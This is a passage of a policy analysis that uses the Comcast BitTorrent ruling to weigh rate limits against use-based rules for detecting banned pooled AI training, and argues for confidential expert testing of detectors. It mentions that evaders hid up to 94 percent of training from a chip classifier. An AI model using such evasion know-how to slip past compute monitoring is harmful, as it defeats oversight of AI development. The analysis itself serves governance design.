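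Comcast then adopted limits that did not depend on which program sent the traffic. Bastian, Klieber and colleagues (2010) say in *Comcast's Protocol-Agnostic Congestion Management System* that the company finished installing the new system on December 31, 2008. In April 2010, a federal appeals court overturned the FCC's order because the commission hadn't shown that it had the legal authority to issue it. An inspector's powers under a link rule likewise need an explicit legal basis.

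The case also shows why operators might prefer a rate limit to a use-based rule. An operator can check its compliance by measuring its own traffic, without having to predict how someone else's detector will classify a backup. But Comcast could ignore the application because its problem was congestion, which depends on how much data people send. The harm from pooled training doesn't depend on data volume, and a limit loose enough for ordinary replication would also let through a low-communication training run, which the rule is meant to bar.

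BitTorrent was also a lawful program, whereas the agreement would prohibit pooled training. Martin said that providers could still block the sharing of unlawful content (Washington Times, 2008), so the ruling is a poor argument against use-based rules in general. Comcast also ran the equipment and could see what it was restricting, while an inspector would be trying to classify encrypted traffic on equipment that someone else controls.

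Martin's complaint about secrecy applies more directly, because operators should know what the rule bars, what happens after a flag and how to contest it. Publishing the detector itself is riskier. Evaders who could study Rahman and Tajdari's chip classifier initially hid up to 94 percent of their training from it. Independent experts could test the detector in confidence and publish its error rates, which would let operators challenge an inaccurate detector without learning how to evade it.
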